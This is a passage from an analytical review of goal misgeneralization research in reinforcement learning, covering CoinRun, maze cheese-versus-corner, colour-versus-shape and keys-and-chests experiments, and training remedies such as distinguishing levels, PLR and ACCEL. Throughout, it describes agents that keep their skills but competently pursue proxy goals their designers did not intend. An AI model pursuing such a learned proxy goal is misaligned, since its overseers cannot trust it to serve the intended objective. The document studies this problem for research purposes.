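| Shah and colleagues | Average reward | The same agent with an invisible coin | Nearly identical |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Share of levels with the coin collected | A random mixture of rightward moves | 59.13% against 55.50% |

### The other 40.87%

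Armstrong and colleagues don't separate the remaining 40.87% of levels into those where the agent competently reached the wall and those where it died or got stuck. They describe an example of each. In one level, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it. In another, it stays on the left, away from a group of monsters.

The second example is hard to classify. The coin lay in front of the monsters, so an agent that headed for it could have collected it and ended the episode before they got close. The trained agent was trying to go right, so it needed to get past them. Anyone sorting episodes by outcome would record a capability failure, since the agent reached neither the coin nor the end of the level, even though the intended goal didn't require getting past the monsters.

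The share of competent failures has a lower bound. Suppose the agent would die or get stuck in a share d of levels if there were no coin to stop it on the way. As long as moving the coin doesn't change how the agent handles obstacles, capability failures can't exceed d, so competent failures make up at least 40.87% − d of all levels.

| Levels the agent can't finish (d) | Competent failures, as a share of all levels | Competent share of failures |
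|---|---|---|
| 2% | At least 38.9% | At least 95% |
| 10% | At least 30.9% | At least 76% |
| 28.3% | At least 12.6% | At least 31% |

The upper rows are more likely, because Langosco and colleagues describe capability failures in ordinary levels as rare, and Armstrong and colleagues followed their method. If d is 10% or less, the agent was still competent in at least three quarters of its failures. It would have kept its skill in at least nine levels out of ten, including the many in which it picked up the coin by luck.

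The last row comes from ACE, a proprietary algorithm that Armstrong and colleagues propose as a remedy. It collects images from 50 moved-coin levels without any reward and compares them with the training levels to form two candidate reward functions. In CoinRun, these correspond to going right and getting the coin. A person looks at one image for each candidate and picks the correct one. After 100,000 further steps of training on the chosen candidate, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. A "prudent" version, which pursued the average of both candidates without a human choice, collected it in 65.42%.

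Armstrong and colleagues call the first result a more than fourfold improvement because one agent beat the simple rightward policy by 16.20 percentage points and the other by 3.63. The share of levels in which the agent collected the coin rose by 12.57 percentage points.

Even the ACE agent missed the coin in 28.3% of levels, and Armstrong and colleagues don't divide these failures into types either. If the agent headed for the coin every time, most of these misses were failures of capability, and the standard agent may have had a similar weakness. The extra training could also have made the ACE agent less skilled, or the agent may still have run past some coins. A record of where each episode ended would answer most of these questions, and a program could produce it without anyone watching a video.

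### Why the agent's skill survived

Moving the coin changes almost nothing that the agent's skills depend on. The platforms, pits and enemies stay where they were, and the buttons have the same effects. The picture also hardly changes. Trinh and colleagues trained an anomaly detector on screens from ordinary levels and used it to decide when the agent should ask for help. With raw images as input, the detector did only slightly better than rules based on the agent's own uncertainty. The researchers suggest this is because the coin takes up too few pixels to stand out from the background, the ground and the monsters.

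Agents therefore stay competent in this test mostly because of how it was designed. Koch and colleagues say they designed their experiments to make goal misgeneralization look as different as possible from ordinary failures. In slides for a machine-learning conference, Langosco and colleagues show both kinds of failure in CoinRun. Moving the coin produces goal misgeneralization and changing the image's contrast produces a capability failure, so the researchers in effect choose which failure they will see when they choose what to change.

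A made-up example shows how much that choice affects the result. Suppose an agent still gets through 95% of levels after the coin moves, but only 10% after the contrast changes. If half the test levels have a moved coin and half have changed contrast, it stays competent in 52.5% of them. If 90% have a moved coin and 10% have changed contrast, the figure is 86.5%. The agent is the same in both tests, and we can't tell from either percentage which changes it would meet outside them.

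This criticism has a good reply. Langosco and colleagues set out to show that an agent can keep its abilities and pursue the wrong goal, and one clear case is enough to show that, without a base rate. Holding the obstacles fixed is also ordinary experimental practice. If the researchers had changed them too, nobody could have told whether the agent missed the coin because it lacked skill or because it was pursuing something else. The 2021 paper states that the experiments don't prove that such failures will occur in problems of interest.

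The same behaviour appeared across ten seeds and under a different training algorithm, and three other teams reproduced it. These results suggest not only that agents can run past the coin, but that they usually do, at least with this training and this change to the level.

Koch and colleagues think there are good arguments that the failure will matter in practice, but those arguments concern how easily an agent picks up a wrong goal. They don't establish how many real changes resemble a moved coin, which leaves every skill usable, and how many resemble a change of contrast. A delivery robot that learned to go to the front door because customers always waited there would travel as well as ever if a customer waited in the garden, but it might not reach either place on the first day of snow.

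## Mazes with moved or ambiguous goals

In a maze with two possible targets, researchers can measure an agent's preference by which target it reaches and, separately, its skill by how directly it gets there. Preference and skill are harder to separate in CoinRun, because an agent can die before its target is clear or run into a coin by accident. Nothing in these mazes kills the agent, so it can fail only by going to the wrong target or reaching neither.

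### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues built three maze tasks alongside their coin experiment. In the simplest, based on Procgen's Maze, the cheese was in the upper right corner of every training maze and in a random place in the test mazes. In testing, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues don't report how often it reached the corner or got lost on the way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later rebuilt this task with mazes of a fixed size and simpler layouts.

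In the second task, the researchers trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it couldn't rely on location. They then tested it in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem instead, leaving out mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow objects.

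Langosco and colleagues add that the agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it is unclear whether the 102 trials include those attempts. If they do, the remaining 11% mixes trips to the red line with attempts in which the agent got stuck. If they don't, the 89% measures only the agent's preference, and the test doesn't show how often the agent stayed competent.

The third task, Keys and Chests, is adapted from Heist. The agent picks up keys, uses one key to open each chest, and earns a reward only for opening chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

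An agent that collects spare keys wastes time, but it still earns the full reward if it then opens all the chests. That might not count as goal misgeneralization under Definition 2.1, which requires low reward. However, Langosco and colleagues show a much lower average return in the test mazes than in training. How much of this drop comes from the agent's behaviour depends on whether it could open as many chests in the test mazes as in training.

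Another habit hurt the agent's performance more. The game displays collected keys in the top right of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these images, leaving chests unopened. It was still pursuing keys, but these were out of reach. Anyone who recorded only its position would see an agent stuck in a corner and count that as a capability failure.

### Objects too small to see

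Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reproduce the gem result with the original code and found that objects were often missing from the images the agent received. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, so each square in a 25 by 25 grid is two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared from the smaller image about half the time, and the gem about a fifth of the time. Objects that remained visible covered one to four pixels.

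Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the original result "relatively weak" because the agent often couldn't see the red line. A rough calculation of how much this matters assumes that the two objects disappear independently, that an agent goes to whichever object it can see, and that it finds either one equally often when it sees neither.

| Objects visible | Share of mazes | Gem reached by an indifferent agent | Gem reached by an agent that always prefers yellow |
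|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Gem only | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Line only | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| All mazes | 100% | 65% | 85% |

An agent with no preference would therefore reach the gem in 65% of mazes. With 102 trials, the reported 89% has a margin of error of about six points, so it still suggests a strong preference for the gem. But the agent would have seen both objects in only about 41 of those trials. It also had at most a few pixels to recognize a shape by, so this is a poor test of colour against shape.

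The missing objects also affect the measurement of skill. The yellow line must often have been invisible in training too, so the agent may have learned to search for a goal it couldn't see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it learned to follow the left-hand wall. This method is slow, so the agent can run out of time without having lost any skill.

### Measuring skill and preference separately

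To avoid these problems, Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and made every maze 5 by 5 squares. They also removed dead ends so one object could never block the only path to the other. Reaching either object ended the episode. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours, and they trained over 1,000 agents. Within each group, the agents differed only in their training seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 held-out levels.

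The measure of skill was average episode length. A trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent moving at random takes about 96. A success rate would have distinguished them poorly, because the random agent also usually reaches an object before the time limit.

The average number of steps can be misleading when an agent gets stuck. If an agent stays stuck until step 500 in a share s of levels and finishes the rest in 4 steps, its average is 4 + 496s. An agent stuck in 18.5% of levels would therefore have the same average as random movement, despite playing perfectly in the rest. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that an agent could average 200 steps with a median of 4, which by this formula means getting stuck in about 40% of levels. They say such cases were rare.

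The researchers measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other. An agent can step on the other object by accident, so they first tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated a score of 80% as a full preference.

The first 100 agents were trained to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, most kept their skill and strongly preferred the gem, while several kept their skill but had no preference. When the line was green, most agents kept their skill, but many now preferred the line to the gem. When it was blue, some agents lost skill. Ramanauskas and Şimşek plot each agent's preference against its skill but don't give percentages.

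This is still the clearest evidence from the mazes that agents usually stay competent when the target changes. But it comes from very small mazes, where a competent route takes four steps. An agent could keep enough skill to solve such a maze and still get lost in one that measures 25 by 25 squares.

### What the agents were detecting

A colour image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red grid or the green one. On a black background, a red line doesn't appear in the green grid. An agent that relies on green would therefore go to the yellow gem because it is the only object the agent can see, although an observer would record a preference for colour over shape.

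To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, and many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second, less than the researchers had expected.

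In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which appears only in the red grid. They expected no goal misgeneralization because the agents had only one grid to learn from. But when they tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for the gem, a result the researchers say they can't explain.

Colour also affected skill. The agents that preferred the red line to the green one were somewhat less skilful in that test, while those that preferred green were not. Another 200 agents trained and played on grey backgrounds, and many more of them lost skill when the objects changed. The background does not change the route an agent should take, so such a loss probably begins with what the agent sees.

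Some agents may have mistaken an unfamiliar object for part of the maze. Agents trained on a red line chose it over a blue or green line more than 80% of the time, which is more often than a full preference for red should produce, so they must have been avoiding the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that they may have perceived it as a wall. An agent that did so could also get stuck behind the line, which might explain some of the skill lost with blue lines, although nobody has tested this.

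When both objects were invisible, a few agents still reached one in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement. They must have been searching the maze in some orderly way. Agents can therefore keep some skill without a visible target, and a long route doesn't always mean that an agent has forgotten how to navigate.

### Differences between training seeds

Agents trained identically except for the random seed often preferred different objects, as with the red and green lines. They performed equally well on their training task, so testing them on ordinary held-out levels would not have revealed the difference. A study that trains only one agent may therefore report a preference that another seed would reverse.

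Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for rarer behaviour by training 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three colour grids, which gives an agent more ways to find the line. Each agent played 1,000 levels in each of 11 tests with different pairs of objects. Some of the unusual agents differed in preference and others in skill:

- Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly capable.
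- Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.
- Agent-9510 lost much of its skill when the maze contained two white lines, although white lines were what it had trained to reach.
- Agent-2505 had no colour preference and stayed highly capable in every test.

The researchers describe such outliers as occurring on a scale of 1 in 500. With only one case among 512 agents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The estimate also covers only one particular oddity at a time. The researchers searched 22 measurements per agent with several methods, so the share of agents that are unusual in some way must be higher.

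With 1,000 levels per test, the error is only about three percentage points, so chance differences between test levels can't explain the strongest cases. The researchers dismiss one odd result, an agent with circular preferences, because its scores were all between 45% and 50%.

If a behaviour occurs in 1 of 500 training runs, a study of ten agents would miss it about 98% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require roughly 1,500 agents. Training that many agents is feasible in a 5-by-5 maze, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that nobody could repeat the experiment with the largest AI models.

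### A choice between the cheese and the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested a single network with 3.5 million parameters, which Langosco and colleagues had trained, in thousands of mazes. In its training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the 5 by 5 area of squares at the top right.

The mazes contain no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left. In some mazes the cheese lies on the path to the corner, so the mouse will find it whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner. In others, the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a fork, which Mini and colleagues call a decision square. They generated 10,000 mazes and discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in the area where it was placed during training. This left 5,239 mazes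 in which the mouse had to choose between the two paths.

The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes. An earlier blog post by the team, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, gives 69.1% for a different sample. This looks much better than the result for the mouse that ignored the cheese, but that mouse had always found its cheese in the same place in training. Mini and colleagues report that networks trained with the cheese in a 1-by-1 or 2-by-2 area at the top right did not pursue it outside the 5-by-5 area.

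Discarding the other mazes makes the choice clearer but lowers the success rate. If the mouse found the cheese in all 4,761 discarded mazes, its success rate over the full 10,000 would be 85%. A designer who placed the cheese at random would see that rate, but about half of the successes would come from mazes where the mouse's behavior doesn't show which of the two goals it is pursuing.

The remaining 28.6% of the contested mazes are harder to interpret because the analysis records only whether the mouse got the cheese. In some mazes, the mouse reached neither the cheese nor the corner, and the appendix doesn't describe removing these cases. The mazes where the mouse didn't get the cheese therefore include both competent trips to the corner and capability failures. In the blog post, the team says it had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed mazes that didn't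 fit as exceptions.

These numbers still limit how common each outcome can be. Finding cheese in an unfamiliar part of the maze normally takes skill, so the mouse was competent in at least 71.4% of the contested mazes. It competently pursued the corner in at most 28.6%. Narrowing the range would require checking where the mouse ended up in the other 1,500 or so mazes. It would also require a rule for how close counts as reaching the corner, because in some mazes the mouse heads that way and stops short.

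Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome from the layout. Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as any of these distances grew. The researchers conclude that the network pursues different goals in different situations and doesn't pick between them at random. The effect of straight-line distance is odd for an agent trained to collect reward quickly, since only the number of steps affects how long the trip takes. The researchers are less confident about the effect of straight-line distance from the fork than about the effect of the number of steps.

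A loss of skill could produce part of the same pattern. A mouse has more chances to go wrong on a long path, so it would miss distant cheese more often even if its goal were always the cheese. But in one comparison, Mini and colleagues lengthened the path while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and the network became far less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. The mouse reaches the fork before it can get lost on the longer path, so this is better evidence of a change in goal.

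### Several goals in one network

The network's internal signals also suggest that it can pursue more than one goal. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the cheese's location. When they replaced the signals in these channels with signals from other mazes, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. When they subtracted the signal that distinguishes a maze with cheese from one without it, the mouse often ignored the cheese and went towards the top right.

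The same network can therefore guide the mouse to either place, depending partly on the layout. The network pursues the intended goal in most contested mazes and apparently a wrong one in others, so it has no obvious label under Definition 2.1 and needs scoring episode by episode.

Shah and colleagues' stricter definition requires that the agent be able to do the intended task. The maze network also fits this definition better than Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun agent does. The network represents the cheese internally and often goes to it, so when it competently goes to the corner instead, the reason is probably not a lack of ability.

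### Mazes with unfamiliar objects

Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents with PPO in 8-by-8 mazes for *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, the largest recent study of this kind. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some then trained on a second goal, and some had a worthless object in the maze as a distraction. The researchers tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object it reached first or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

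The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent using the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players, then used the scores to predict held-out choices. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object 89.73% of the time. Training on one goal at a time gave the agents no reason to rank other objects consistently, so this is some evidence that their behaviour stayed orderly.

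Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the original gem result. The objects were 16 pixels wide, so the agents could see shapes that would have been almost unrecognizable in the original mazes. The networks and colours also differed. The preference depended on the training object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects.

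Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so a difference between any two agents could be due to their random seeds. Their averages over many agents are more reliable. On average, agents trained on two goals in turn still valued the colour or shape of the first goal after training on the second, so an old goal can compete with a new one.

Their scores also show that agents typically didn't pursue most objects. Reaching neither object has a score of zero, so the chance of that outcome in a maze with objects A and B is

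P(neither) = 1 / (1 + 10^(V_A/400) + 10^(V_B/400))

where V_A and V_B are the objects' scores. If both scores were −100, the agent would reach neither object in 47% of attempts. The average score was negative, but Brown and Young don't give the overall share of attempts that ended this way.

Even a high share would not prove that the agents had lost their skill. An agent trained to reach a red cross may have no reason to approach a black ring or a blue diamond, like the agent that seeks red things in a maze without any. Each object appears in 23 of the 276 pairs, so the data could help distinguish a lost skill from a missing target. If an agent reliably reached its training object in those 23 pairs but reached nothing in many of the others, it probably kept its skill and lacked a target.

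Agents may not have reached even a familiar goal every time. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. In that model, the value of a fully trained agent's own goal settles at 1/τ, where τ is a fitted constant of 0.698. This gives the agent a chance of 1/(1 + e^(−1.43)), or about 81%, of reaching the goal when it is the only object in the maze. This is only a rough estimate, because it comes from fitting one constant to all the agents rather than from measuring their success rates.

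The training curves are more encouraging about whether agents keep their skills. When Brown and Young switched an agent to a new goal, its reward often dropped and then recovered rapidly. In some cases it didn't drop at all, because the new object shared a colour or shape that the agent already pursued. One would expect a quick recovery if the agent could still navigate and only had to learn a new target. However, Brown and Young show these curves for selected agents, and an agent that recovers after more training may still have failed every time before that training.

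## How training variety changes the kind of failure

Researchers can make training more varied by adding layouts, such as new arrangements of walls, pits and enemies, or by adding distinguishing levels, in which an agent loses reward by pursuing the proxy goal. Adding layouts helps agents learn skills that carry over to unfamiliar levels, while adding distinguishing levels makes training more likely to remove the proxy goal. Competent failures should therefore be most common in agents that have trained on many layouts but few distinguishing levels.

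In CoinRun, agents become nearly optimal players when they have enough training levels and time, as Cobbe and colleagues intended. The coin is at the far end of every ordinary level. If someone moved it and the agents kept running to the end, those trained with little variety would often fail on the way, while those trained with more would nearly always reach the end, where the coin no longer was. The extra layouts would make the agents better at reaching the end without giving them any reason to look for the coin.

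### Moving some of the training coins

Koch and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time, then tested them in levels where it was always placed randomly. Agents ran past the coin less often as random placement became more common in training, and even 2% made a large difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe 2% as enough to prevent goal misgeneralization in this game.

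Moving a few of the training coins changed what the agents pursued, even though an agent would have lost very little reward by ignoring those coins. The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained missed 40.87% of randomly placed coins. If 2% of training coins are placed randomly, an agent like that loses 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%, of the available reward.

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could move during training. The smallest range that worked was the last 20% of the level. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over that range coped with coins anywhere. The positions were drawn in steps of 10% of the level's length, so about two thirds of these coins were probably short of the end. An agent that missed 41% of those would lose about 27% of the reward, which gives it a much stronger incentive to notice the coin.

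The team that ran the first CoinRun sweep also ran one in mazes, where they could restrict the cheese to a region around the top-right corner. The size of the region matters because the cheese can change position often and still stay near the corner. With a 2-by-2 region, the cheese is outside the corner square in roughly three quarters of mazes, but a mouse that always goes to the top right still gets within a step or two of it.

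Placing the cheese in a larger region during training isn't always enough either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on a mixture of mazes with the cheese in the corner and mazes with it somewhere in a square region around the corner, then tested them with the cheese anywhere. Agents trained on a fixed mixture had low returns whatever the size of the region. Methods that more often showed the agent mazes with the cheese outside the corner did better in some cases.

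### Situations that arise later in an episode

Longer episodes can also make training more varied, even if the levels start the same way. In the game with apples, shields and monsters, agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. When Shah and colleagues trained agents on 100-step episodes instead, the agents often outlived the monsters, and in 200-step tests they behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as a random agent.

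In another of their games, the agents met the revealing situations only because they had become skilful. An agent earned a point for each tree it chopped in a 10-by-10 grid with up to ten trees. New trees grew more slowly when few were left. With n trees standing, the chance of a new one at each step was

r = max(r_min, r_max · ln(1 + n) / ln(1 + n_max))

with r_max = 0.3, n_max = 10 and r_min = one in a million. The chance was about 22% with five trees standing and 9% with one. With none, the average wait was a million steps.

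Untrained agents rarely chopped a tree, so early training always rewarded faster chopping. Once the agents chopped well, they cleared nearly every grid and then earned almost nothing for a long time. They eventually learned to leave trees standing when only a few remained. In runs where the minimum growth rate was zero, the trees never grew back.

The agents kept learning throughout, so training could correct them after the damage. But if a designer had stopped training at the first peak in reward, the result would have been a competent agent with a goal close to "chop as fast as possible". In this kind of environment, a count of the situations an agent meets early in training may not include the ones that matter most.

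### Three tasks with rare distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran the most detailed sweep, testing whether trained agents behave as their theorems would suggest. They built three tasks in grids of 13 by 13 squares, where each square had a 25% chance of containing a wall. In each task, they mixed ordinary levels with a share α of distinguishing ones. They varied α from 0.001% to 10% and also tried 0% and 100%.

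Agents trained for 200 million steps on the mouse tasks and 400 million on Keys and Chests. The researchers then measured each agent's average return in 256 distinguishing levels. The last column of the table gives the approximate α needed for domain randomization, which samples levels from the fixed mixture, to produce agents that did well in that test.

| Task | Ordinary training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
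|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |

The agents trained in 256 copies of the game at once, with a new batch of levels every 128 steps, so a run of 200 million steps used about 1.6 million levels. About 16 of these were distinguishing levels at α = 0.001%, 16,000 at 1% and 160,000 at 10%. The corner-seeking mouse kept its wrong goal after roughly 16,000 mazes in which the cheese was usually somewhere else.

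That mouse lost about 1% of its training reward by going to the corner, slightly more than the 0.8% that a similar agent would have lost in CoinRun at α = 2%. But the CoinRun agents learned to pursue the coin and the mouse didn't learn to pursue the cheese, so how much reward a wrong goal loses doesn't by itself determine whether training removes it. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent running right often touches a moved coin by accident and gets the full reward, while a mouse heading for a corner probably finds cheese elsewhere less often. The two experiments also differed in their networks' settings and in how often the agents repeated levels, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

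The thresholds also depend on details the designers chose. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse's observations encoded the dish's position in six grids and the cheese's in only one, which made the dish easier to learn. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded the dish in only one grid, domain randomization was somewhat robust even at small values of α. Adding more copies made domain randomization much more likely to produce a dish-seeking mouse. The levels and the reward were the same in all these versions.

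Longer training helped a little. With α = 0.1%, agents in the dish task gradually stopped going to the wrong place as training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization didn't correct the behavior. After 1.5 billion steps, an agent at 0.1% would have met about 12,000 distinguishing levels, close to the 16,000 that an agent at 1% meets in an ordinary run. The number of distinguishing levels may therefore matter as well as their share, although this comparison rests on three training runs per setting.

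Agents near the threshold could also find the cheese in some positions and miss it in others. The researchers placed the cheese at each of 122 positions in one maze from the corner task. As α rose, the area in which the mouse found the cheese generally grew, but some agents had blind spots where they missed it.

### Return on the proxy goal

A low return in a distinguishing level could mean that the mouse went to the corner or that it got lost. To find out which, Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored the same agents on the proxy goals, which they never used for training. A mouse scored a point for its first visit to the corner in one task and for taking the dish in another. In Keys and Chests, where a proxy is harder to define, they recorded the average number of keys the agent was carrying.

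Agents that found little cheese reached the proxy goal, the corner or the dish, more often. As α rose, they found more cheese and reached the proxy goal less often. With one exception, the agents also did well in ordinary levels whatever the training mixture. Together, these results are good evidence that, at least in the two mouse tasks, the agents kept their skill but learned the wrong goal when distinguishing levels were rare.

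The exception was Keys and Chests, where agents trained only on distinguishing levels did worse in the ordinary ones because they had never seen a maze with few keys and many chests. Replacing all the ordinary levels removed one kind of failure but introduced another.

The dish task comes closest to a full count of outcomes. An episode ends when the mouse takes the cheese or the dish, so when the two are apart, the mouse can get the cheese, the dish or neither. Episodes where it gets neither include capability failures and mazes where walls cut it off from both. Adding the cheese and dish scores would therefore give a rough lower limit on how often the mouse stayed competent. For example, if it took the cheese in 20% of episodes and the dish in 65%, it would have acted competently in at least 85% of all episodes, and in at least 65 of every 80 episodes where it missed the cheese.

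In the corner task, the proxy score understates competence more. The generator for distinguishing levels can put a wall in the corner, which should happen in about a quarter of mazes. When the corner is open, walls cut the mouse off from it about 18% of the time. Even a perfect corner-seeking mouse could therefore reach the corner in only about 0.75 × 0.82, or 62%, of test mazes. In the rest, it might press against a wall near the corner and appear incompetent.

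The evidence is weaker in Keys and Chests. An agent that wanders through a maze with ten keys will pick up several by accident, so collecting many keys doesn't prove that it was looking for them. A comparison with random play would show how much of the score comes from luck.

### Replaying and editing levels

If distinguishing levels are rare but useful, training can include them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods that do this without information about the proxy goal. Both search for levels with high regret, which should include those where a corner-seeking mouse misses the cheese.

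Prioritized level replay, or PLR, keeps a store of 4,096 levels and works in cycles:

1. In about two cycles out of three, it generates new levels from the ordinary training mixture. The agent plays them but doesn't learn from them, and the program estimates its regret in each.
2. Levels with high enough regret replace those with the lowest regret in the store.
3. In the remaining cycles, the agent trains on levels from the store, mostly those with high regret, and the program updates its estimates.

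After each training cycle, ACCEL, the level-editing method, also makes new versions of the levels the agent has just played, with 12 small edits to each. An edit might add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting square. ACCEL then estimates the regret of the edited levels and stores the best ones. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese or changed the number of keys and chests, so ACCEL could make variations of a distinguishing level but couldn't turn an ordinary level into one.

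Both methods need an estimate of the best achievable return, and the researchers tried an exact version and a practical one. The exact version solves each maze. With the cheese d steps away, the best return is 0.999^(d−1), or about 0.98 for a distance of 20. The practical version takes the highest return the agent has achieved in that level and subtracts the agent's current average.

In the corner task, domain randomization failed at α = 1%, but every combination of method and estimate produced agents that did well, and some combinations still worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three tasks at every positive share tested. At α = 0.001%, a training run on one of the mouse tasks would have generated only about 16 distinguishing levels. ACCEL could make edited copies of these levels until they formed a large part of the agent's training.

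Further experiments confirm that copying was important. In one variant, the last edit to each level redrew the cheese's position from the original mixture, so a copy of a distinguishing level nearly always became ordinary again. This variant did worse than the main one. Another variant, whose edits could move the cheese anywhere, prevented goal misgeneralization even when α was zero. Those edits in effect supplied the missing levels, so this result doesn't show that regret can remove a wrong goal when no accessible level exposes it.

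### Why ACCEL failed in Keys and Chests

ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests when it used the practical estimate of regret. This estimate can be too low when an agent has never done well in a level. If a mouse has always ignored the cheese in a maze, its highest and current scores there are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, although it could have earned nearly 1. If it then finds the cheese once by accident, the estimate rises to nearly 1 and the level is likely to stay in the store.

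In Keys and Chests, an agent is much less likely to reach the best score by accident. It would have to open three chests quickly, and distinguishing levels contain only three. Ordinary levels contain ten, so chance successes are more common there. The practical estimate therefore understated regret in the levels that the agent most needed. This hurt ACCEL more than PLR, apparently because ACCEL also copied the levels that the estimate wrongly favoured.

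The exact estimate avoided this problem, but the program had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each level. This is feasible in a small game whose rules the designers know completely. Most practical tasks have no such solver, so the results with the practical estimate better indicate what these methods can do now.

### Hard levels can destroy skill

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a rule that favoured levels where the agent earned the least, whether or not it could have earned more. This rule tends to select impossible levels. In the corner task, mazes with unreachable cheese made up about 80% of the store for most mixtures, compared with about 18% of newly generated ordinary mazes.

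The resulting agents did badly in both ordinary and distinguishing levels. They rarely received reward during training, so they had little to learn from. This capability failure came from levels that a designer might have described as a tougher and more varied test. Using regret avoids the problem because an impossible level has no regret. The best achievable return there is zero, so the agent can't fall short of it.

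### From thresholds to realistic training

In all these sweeps, the researchers chose the proxy and set α themselves. Developers of practical systems usually know neither, and they face many possible proxies, each with its own share of distinguishing levels. If a piece of yellow cheese appears outside the corner in 10% of mazes, those mazes distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner" but not from "go to yellow things". The training set then has an α of 10% for the corner proxy and zero for the yellow proxy.

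Inspecting the training levels helps only if the inspector knows what to look for. Even then, distinguishing levels are easy to miss when their share is near the measured thresholds. If they make up 1% of all levels, a random sample of 100 will contain none about 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 5% of the time.

Regret-based methods avoid part of this difficulty because they don't need a description of the proxy. But they can't help if every available level fits more than one goal, a property Friedl and colleagues call "goal-environment ambiguity".

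The thresholds are also hard to apply to other tasks. About 2% was enough in CoinRun, while the grid tasks needed 1% or 10%, and even showing the dish fewer times changed the figure. The effect of network size is uncertain. Koch and colleagues suggest that a larger network may be less likely to learn a proxy when the true reward is hard to predict, because it can model that reward better. But it may also keep more of its skill in unfamiliar conditions, so any wrong goal it did learn would more often lead to a competent failure.

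Realistic training also tends to happen in stages, so an agent may bring an old goal to a new task. In Brown and Young's model of their maze agents, each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training raises the rewarded object's value until it reaches a fixed ceiling, which is 1 in the table. In a simplified version where colours and shapes are equally easy to learn and their values start at zero, each increase is split equally between the object's colour and shape.

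| Training so far | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already values the red cross at 0.5 because it is red. Training on the red cross adds the other 0.5, but half of that goes to red again, so the agent ends up valuing crosses half as much as if it had trained on the red cross alone. It would therefore tend to choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, even though its most recent training rewarded a cross.

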